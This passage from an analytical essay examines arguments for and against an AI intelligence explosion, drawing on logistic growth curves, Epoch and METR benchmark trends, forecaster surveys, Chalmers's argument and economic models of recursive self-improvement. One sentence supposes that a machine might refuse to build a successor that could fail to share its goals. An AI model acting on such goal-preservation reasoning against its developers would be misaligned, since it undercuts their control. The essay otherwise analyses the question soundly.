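People made this kind of extrapolation long before computer chips existed. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1904, the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. He later applied the law to thought itself and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

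The Economist made fun of such reasoning in a 2014 piece about turkeys, which Floridi quotes at length. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds by 2014. If the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is sound, since growth of just under 1% a year gives a turkey of about 128 pounds after 150 years and one with some thirty times the mass of the Earth after 6,000.

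The joke works because we know a lot about turkeys apart from their growth curve. Their legs and hearts would fail long before they reached the size of a house, and farmers would have no use for them. We would therefore know roughly where the limit is even if the curve had never wavered. For AI, the only limits we know independently of past growth are the physical limits on computing, which are far above present machines. The turkey example shows that we can't infer the distant future from a growth curve alone, but it gives us no reason to think AI is near its limit.

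### A worked example

Floridi's alternative to the exponential is the sigmoid, or S-curve, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. Its standard form is the logistic function. For a quantity that starts at 1 it is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−rt))

where t is time, K is the ceiling and r is the initial rate of growth. While N is small compared with K, it grows almost exactly like an exponential. As it approaches K, the growth slows in proportion to the room that remains, and it is fastest in absolute terms when N is half of K. If the quantity at first doubles every year, then r is the natural logarithm of 2 and e^(−rt) is simply 2^(−t).

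Two such quantities could both start at 1 and double yearly at first, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of a million.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 100 | about 512,000 |

At year 3 the two differ by less than 7%, although one ceiling is ten thousand times higher than the other. Any real measurement of technical progress has a larger error than that. We also never know the initial rate exactly, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. A third quantity with no ceiling, growing by a factor of 1.955 a year, would also be at about 7.5 in year 3. The difference becomes hard to miss only around year 5, when the lower curve is a quarter of the way to its ceiling.

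Early data are almost no help in predicting where growth will stop. Believers who extend the curve to infinity are assuming a very high ceiling. Doubters are right that exponentials always flatten, but they have not said when. The timing matters because growth that flattens far above the human level is enough for Good's argument about ultraintelligence.

Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis long disagreed on this point. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis's research supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, and Modis thinks Kurzweil misread it. He holds that anything subject to competition follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over with a steeper curve, and that the series as a whole rises exponentially. He says he and Modis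 disagree only about how long the levelling will take.

Modis's record shows that S-curves are no safer to extend than exponentials. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had said his 72% figure was only notional, but this should have been an easy case because a percentage of the population cannot exceed 100. Fisher and Severini complain that forecasters who apply the same curve to the history of technology, which has no such maximum, assume what they were supposed to explain.

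### The measured trends

Howard asked in 2017 whether there was a measure of the "sophistication" of AI that one could plot on a graph. There are now several, all imperfect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Any single benchmark soon becomes useless because the best models approach full marks, but combining tests of different difficulty lets Epoch keep comparing models after that happens. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

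Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen more or less steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year. That month OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026.

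None of this looks like levelling off. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for longer than any other model has. A new technique then came along and growth sped up, much as Kurzweil's cascade would predict, though an observer near the end of GPT-4's lead might easily have thought that progress had reached its limit. One such case does not establish a law, and another technique may not arrive the next time growth slows.

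The speed-up is also less dramatic than some believers think. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in November 2026, separated the index by company. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025 and then took the lead. Some people who looked only at the leading models saw two accelerations and credited the second to AI systems helping to write their successors. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and its progress was roughly linear before and after. This reading is plausible, though the data are sparse, and it is a good reason not to treat the recent pace as the start of a runaway acceleration.

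Another measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. It estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Epoch AI found that growth on this measure also sped up in October 2024, by about 40%.

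METR (May 2026) warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that mark. If the published figures stop rising now, the reason may be a shortage of long test tasks rather than a limit on the machines. The time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is lower than most jobs require.

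The same two years of progress thus look linear on Epoch's scale and exponential on METR's. The shape depends on the units chosen, and neither is the true one, so the argument over whether AI grows "exponentially" is partly about how to measure progress. Neither scale defines a level that counts as ultraintelligence, so nobody can predict when it will arrive by extending the trend.

High scores also overstate what the systems can do at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, which dates from 17 November 2026, answered only 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches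 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch's experiments with a complex board game suggest that current systems also struggle to learn from their own experience, which people do all the time.

These results are evidence against the view that superintelligent machines already exist. They are weaker evidence about the trend in AI capabilities, since the models of 2024 would presumably have done worse.

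### Where the ceiling might be

Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but he tells sceptics that "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", whether at today's level or just below the human one. The logistic example supports him, since the curve so far is compatible with many ceilings. It would be a coincidence if a method based on silicon and huge quantities of text reached its limit at exactly the level of ability that evolution happened to produce in humans.

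But there is one serious argument for a ceiling near the human level, which is that language models learn from what people have written. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that where nobody can say what a good outcome is, AI has to copy what humans do, and that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". They also mention "model collapse", in which systems trained on the output of other systems get stuck repeating themselves.

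Acemoglu's condition is important. In chess, mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so a system can practise and keep whatever works, without a human example to copy. AlphaZero surpassed every human player in this way. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the companies' growing use of such training. In management or design, success is much harder to define, so the human level may well be a real obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's scores fit this pattern only in part. Lee gives it a record 170 on the mathematical part of the index but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, even though programs are fairly easy to test.

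Alexander's argument therefore works better against a general ceiling than against particular ones. It also supports a weaker conclusion than he sometimes draws. If there is no good argument for putting the ceiling at any particular point, there is none for putting it far above us either. Ignorance about the ceiling is a reason to give ultraintelligence a substantial probability, but not to say that it will come "at some point", as if only the date were uncertain.

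The near future is a little clearer. In November 2026 METR assessed how fast research was moving at Anthropic and, according to a summary by the visualisation group Globaia, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months. METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and thought it might be missing some. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

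### Who has forecast well

Floridi treats experts' failed predictions as a reason to ignore believers in the singularity. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse in 1996. When it didn't, he liquefied his article in a food processor and drank it. Floridi wishes Singularitarians had the same courage. But Metcalfe's prediction was pessimistic, so it is an odd example of people expecting too much of technology.

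Believers' forecasts have mostly been too early. Good's two dates for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978 and the end of the twentieth century, passed without one, and the straight line to infinity that Adams forecast for 2025 did not appear. Vinge's range runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's dates are still to come. Turing predicted in 1950 that machines would do well at his imitation game within fifty years. They did, but it took about seventy-five.

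The doubters have made a different mistake, which is to underestimate how much later models would improve. In 2022 a group of scholars argued by email about whether larger versions of GPT-3 could eventually do all the intellectual work that humans do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part, recalls that Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander gives examples of such blunders. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and later models could solve much harder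 problems.

Alexander is a party to the dispute and chose the examples himself. Taken literally, Pinker's sentence even holds on Epoch's scale, where the growth is linear. But Pinker has conceded the main point, admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report of September 2026. He still thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated, and worries instead about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints.

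In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says that forecasts of imminent AGI were badly wrong and that the companies have still not delivered it. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks almost all of the "doomers'" predictions have been wrong. But Mock mainly complains that they imagined sensible governments and failed to foresee what the actual American government would do with the technology. That may be true, but it is a separate matter from how capable the machines will become.

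Believers in superintelligence tended to predict dates that passed without its arrival, while doubters tended to name tasks that machines later learned. Doubters can be wrong about tasks such as counting to three and still be right about ultraintelligence, which requires far more. But their record does weaken the case for treating a current blunder as a sign of what machines will be like for the foreseeable future, as Floridi does.

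One response is to refuse to make long-range forecasts. Fisher and Severini attribute this view to the philosopher Margaret Boden, and report that Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years. This position is respectable, but Floridi cannot take it, because his claim that ultraintelligence is "not going to happen" is itself a long-range forecast.

The remaining option is to survey many people, as Bostrom did when he relied on expert surveys in *Superintelligence* and concluded that human-level machines would probably come by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that these surveys reintroduced old Singularitarian ideas under a scientific label. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, because people who think AGI is nonsense seldom answer surveys about when it will arrive. In the later of two studies Bostrom used, only 31%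 of the people invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised.

More recent panels are harder to dismiss in this way. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) set a demanding standard by requiring the system to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", who earned that title by their accuracy on other questions and have no particular attachment to AI.

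Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect it much sooner. In July 2026 they predicted a "weakly general" system by August 2028 and the first general one by October 2032. The gap between 2032 and 2050 comes partly from disagreement and partly from definitions, since Metaculus's definitions do not require a machine to beat top professionals in every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

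These estimates are opinions and could all be wrong, as the experts of 1937 were. But they come from people who know the teapot argument and still put the chance of AGI this century well above one half. The estimates cover only the arrival of AGI, not how far beyond human ability a machine might then go, or how quickly.

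## Whether machines that improve machines would set off an explosion

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion was certain once a machine could design machines better than people can, and Floridi never examines that step. But someone who expects such a machine to be built can still doubt that an explosion would follow. The machine might be better than every human engineer and build a slightly better successor, but the next improvement might take twice as long. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

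### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument into its standard form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguishes three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

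1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their abilities in this way, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The machines might lack interest, since a machine that cannot be sure its successor will share its goals has a reason not to build that successor.

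He supports step 2 by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but having more children does not raise that level. Training a neural network is different, because developers can usually improve the training or enlarge the network.

Step 3 contains Good's loop, and it needs a further premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it. If the thesis is true, the machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 50 generations the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as the people. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the machines keep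 improving for ever but never become 22% more intelligent than the people.

Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained, and cannot show that the same will hold after many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not even link intelligence to design ability.

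These objections seem right, but Chalmers claims more than his argument needs. Step 3 only requires the gains to continue from AI+ to AI++, and they could shrink somewhat along the way.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such an unusual prediction requires unusually strong evidence, and that we should give it a low probability until we have that evidence.

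Accelerating growth has happened before, however. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve and got an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad treats this prediction as a warning, because growth slowed and the United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion. The example is a good reason to doubt predictions of infinite growth, but it doesn't show that feedback loops never speed up, since population growth accelerated for most of human history.

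Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, until only the shrewd fish in deep water are left. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Research on semiconductors became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks this happens because the problems get harder, not because of the researchers, so machines doing the research would also be affected.

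But transistor counts kept doubling throughout those 43 years, because companies made up for the falling productivity with more researchers and money. Human researchers take decades to raise and train. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI could add researchers, perhaps quickly enough to keep up with the growing difficulty. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with AI systems of that standard could run thousands or millions of copies. Thorstad's examples show that ideas get harder to find, but they don't show that the difficulty would grow faster than such a company could add researchers.

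He also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponentially more computing power produced only linear gains. If intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and he reasonably asks what that could mean.

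But whether progress is linear depends on the scale, as it did with Epoch's index and METR's time horizons. Ord explains that chess's Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's odds of winning. A computer that gains the same number of Elo points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and nobody knows which description suits intelligence.

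### Chollet and Walsh

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to the idea of a machine that improves itself in isolation. He argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in language, tools, books and institutions. Billions of people have had human-level brains, but none has designed anything more intelligent than a human. Civilisation might do so over generations. A clever machine would join this collective effort, but could no more outpace it alone than a clever person could.

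Chollet added that we already have systems that improve themselves. Science produces better instruments and methods, which scientists use to do more science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, because each field gets harder and larger groups are harder to coordinate. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies the same reasoning to evolution. A fitter species has a larger population and therefore more useful mutations, and evolution also improves its own mechanisms, but this feedback has not led to a biological singularity.

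Chollet's point about isolation works well against a single isolated machine, but less well against Davidson's company, which would have as many AI researchers as a city has people, all with access to everything people have written and able to copy what one of them learns to all the others. The evidence from science is also less clear than it looks, because the number of scientists never depended closely on what they discovered, while the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run depends directly on discoveries about AI.

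Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, collected several objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). One is that speed alone does not make something more intelligent. A dog that thought much faster still would not play chess. Another is that being intelligent differs from being able to increase one's own intelligence. People are good at many things without knowing how to get better at them. Walsh also pointed out that if each improvement a machine made to itself were half the size of the last, it could keep improving forever without its total gain exceeding twice the first.

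Walsh was right to separate general ability from the ability to improve AI, so it matters that companies now train and test their models on AI research. His example of halving gains is mathematically correct. Whether real gains would shrink like that is the same question Thorstad raised with his fish example, and economists have a way to state it precisely.

### A model of the loop

Ord sets out the model, which recent writers have adapted from the economist Charles Jones. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Jones's equation for the progress of technology is

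rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but researchers duplicate one another's work, so it is usually lower. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Now let AI do all the research. The amount of labour is then the number of chips multiplied by their efficiency, so L rises in proportion to A. With the number of chips fixed, substituting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives

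growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

where k is another constant. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
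|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 21 months | 28 months | 31 months |
| 0 | 1 | 30 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 1.23 | 47 months | 15 years | 136 years |

In the top row the doublings take 6 months, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 and so on. These times form a geometric series that sums to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.812), so the model reaches infinity after about 32 months. In the middle row growth is exponential. In the bottom row there is no explosion, but AI software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in fifteen years.

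The three cases start identically and look much alike for the first year, completing their second doubling at 10.9, 12 and 13.4 months. A fairly small disagreement about λ and β therefore separates people who expect an explosion within three years from people who expect growth to fade.

In this model, efficiency explodes, not intelligence. Ord calls it a "labour explosion", because the result is more and more researchers of the same quality. He thinks this may be a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves cleverer. Good and Chalmers were talking about that kind of improvement, and nobody has a good equation for it.

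Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence* is similar. He calculates the rate of improvement by dividing "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement requires. Thorstad agrees with several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as the chance to train a system on far more data, but thinks they are reasons to expect a few quick improvements rather than a long series.

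### Why no real process reaches infinity

The infinity in the top row is a sign that the model no longer applies. Physical limits cap how efficient software and hardware can become, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equation may still describe the growth well until shortly before it reaches that cap. If the cap is a million times the starting level, the equation may hold through a gain of several hundred thousand times and fail only in the last few weeks.

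Ord identifies a less obvious obstacle, which he calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helped to build. Somebody or something has to design, train and test each new system, but the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped with the next. In the top row, the thirtieth doubling would have to take about ten hours.

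Suppose a system starts at A = 2 and each generation adds A² to its ability. The next values are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. They grow far faster than exponentially, but every value is finite. The continuous version of the rule reaches infinity halfway through the first generation. A process with separate steps can reach infinity only by fitting infinitely many generations into a finite time, so the generations must shorten quickly enough to keep their total length below some limit. Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings, which Ord credits to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, does this. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink towards zero.

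He concludes that a loop of this kind normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. This corrects the mathematics but offers little comfort, because growth from 2 to three million in four generations is still an explosion in any sense that matters to the people affected.

### Chips and experiments

The model assumes that adding AI researchers speeds up progress even if the number of chips is fixed. But researchers also need chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Two economists tried to measure how far extra labour can replace experimental computing, but their results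 were inconclusive.

Another possible bottleneck is that better methods may require larger training runs. So far, new algorithms have helped much more at large scale than at small scale. If this pattern always holds, automated research would soon produce many methods that nobody has enough chips to use. But it may not always hold, because companies knew they would have larger computers every year and so had every reason to look for methods that suit them. If their computing power stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

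Thorstad argues that a process can go no faster than its bottleneck allows. If you speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole goes only ten times faster. This rules out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speedup would still be alarming because it would fit a decade of progress into a year. In interviews that Transformer cites, AI researchers suggested that automation could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20.

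Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, considers experiments in the physical world, where even a more intelligent scientist has to wait for cells to grow. He simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. An agent's intelligence, from 0 to 1, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis rather than a random one. Each test takes the same time for every agent.

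If one hypothesis in a hundred is useful, an agent with intelligence 0.9 picks a useful one 90% of the time and an agent with intelligence 0.1 does so 11% of the time, which makes the more intelligent agent about 8 times faster. However rare useful hypotheses become, its advantage can't exceed ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1). The largest advantage in the simulations was 8.9-fold. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times quicker.

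Luuk built much of this result into his definitions. He caps intelligence scores at 1, so no agent can have a very large advantage over one that scores 0.1. His agents also choose from a list, whereas a good scientist thinks of hypotheses nobody had listed, runs many tests at once, or finds one test that settles ten questions. These objections don't refute his point about waiting, which makes a sudden leap in biology or manufacturing less plausible. But he concedes that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital fields, and most AI research is digital, though some experiments take weeks.

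More chips would ease several of these bottlenecks, and better AI earns money that buys chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model. It runs more slowly because someone has to build the factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition can also stop them, as it did with at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

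Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to quantify this. The lead author works at METR. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without adding more people or chips. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for runaway feedback.

They calculate one pass through the loop, in which better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the better model then adds to the research effort. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on the index. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort brings the same percentage increase in efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

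To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

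The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because a faster engineer does not speed up the experiments. A METR survey of technical workers gave a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The authors used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly increase, which covers every stage of training. Changing only that number in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The estimate of research effort may also be too low, and correcting it would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. In an informal note for METR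 (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reached a more sceptical estimate the same month. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' own formula gives a similar result, about 3.5 to 7 times, if you replace the survey of Anthropic's engineers with METR's lower figures. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI helps researchers today, which a company could measure fairly well.

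The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is near. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, which few people who expect an explosion deny. An explosion requires only that λ be larger than β, and past spending by companies that relied on human researchers is uncertain evidence of whether it will be.

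All these estimates are averages over the recent past. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop that is too weak to set off an explosion this year could therefore become strong enough without any change in method. It could also weaken if AI has already taken over the easiest parts of the research.

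### What the companies have measured

The best evidence would come from inside the AI companies, which have released some of it. According to Naam, OpenAI recorded how often its models completed real research tasks without help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded only 86% of the time. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, both in July 2026 and over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Based on benchmarks, Naam calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol should be able to complete tasks of about four hours at the same success rate. He acknowledges that the benchmark tasks are different, but it is hard to explain a sixteenfold gap by that alone.

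Anthropic reported in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Naam notes that AI systems collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but completed none of it autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for lines of code, which rose about eightfold per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. AI systems write a lot of code, and the number of lines is a poor measure of progress.

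In the same paper, Anthropic also tested judgement by comparing the decisions its researchers made during AI research with Claude's. The 2025 models chose better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence that machines are acquiring the taste to choose experiments, which critics of automated research often say they lack even if they can carry experiments out.

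METR's November assessment of Anthropic went further than any of these. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause of the company's acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". If that is right, nostalgebraist was too quick to doubt that AI systems had helped speed up the development of their successors. But 80% is a guess, and METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal index rather than Epoch's public one.

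The guess is also easy to misread. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled, from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2 units, so AI makes the research about 1.7 times as fast. That would be a remarkable effect for a technology that hardly helped two years earlier. It would not yet be an explosion, because a company can stay at twice its old pace for years. For an explosion, the better models that come out of this work would have to keep raising the pace.

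The doubling may be real. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse reports that Anthropic acknowledged in early November that it might now be advancing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse, who made a video on the subject for The Midas Project, an AI campaign group, thinks Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He may well be right, but meeting that definition does little to settle whether an explosion would follow. *2027*, a post on a personal blog, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Brin was describing researchers and models building the next models together.

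OpenAI's models cannot be left alone for more than 15 minutes, but this is compatible with the large speedup in research reported for Anthropic's. An assistant who needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of the day. The loop can therefore strengthen long before it is fully automated, though the need for human correction also limits its speed. The gain would be much larger if the corrections became unnecessary, but OpenAI's figures give no sign that this was about to happen in July.

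Expert opinion is too divided to settle the matter. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. As Floridi would point out, "could" is a weak claim. When METR asked for probabilities in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast isn't directly comparable with those METR collected, because full automation need not bring acceleration.

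Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think that both sides rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would help more than further argument. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then compares their progress. It would be expensive, though a cheaper version could use AI labour instead of extra researchers.

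### An explosion in some things only

Progress in AI research might also explode without similar progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into AI research for this to happen. Machines could keep getting better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making training cheaper, proving theorems and writing programs, while improving much more slowly at managing a hospital.

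Even the narrow loop could run out of improvements to make. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, further work can at most double it. The paper therefore predicts "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and is then held up by the parts it is not.

Naam thinks machines have been superhuman at chess and Go for years and expects the same in fields such as formal mathematics, but he does not think this amounts to superhuman judgement everywhere. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) criticises what he calls almost the default story of AI progress, in which general superintelligence arrives shortly after companies automate AI research. The companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, and he doubts that success there would quickly carry over to fields where machines lack practice and real-world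 data.

But the separation may not last. While working only to raise a benchmark score, an automated researcher could find a method that lets machines learn from a few examples, as people do, or keep learning while they work. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a way narrow progress could quickly become broad. The missing data for hospitals and factories would then matter much less, because machines could learn the jobs by doing them.

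## Whether intelligence is one thing that a machine could have more of

The argument for an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a quantity. Chalmers's AI, AI+ and AI++ are levels of intelligence, and Epoch's index gives real models a score. Floridi replies that machines have no intelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly and the psychologist Steven Pinker object that there is no single quantity to measure, and both doubt that intelligence alone achieves as much as believers in the explosion think.

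### Adding zeros to zero

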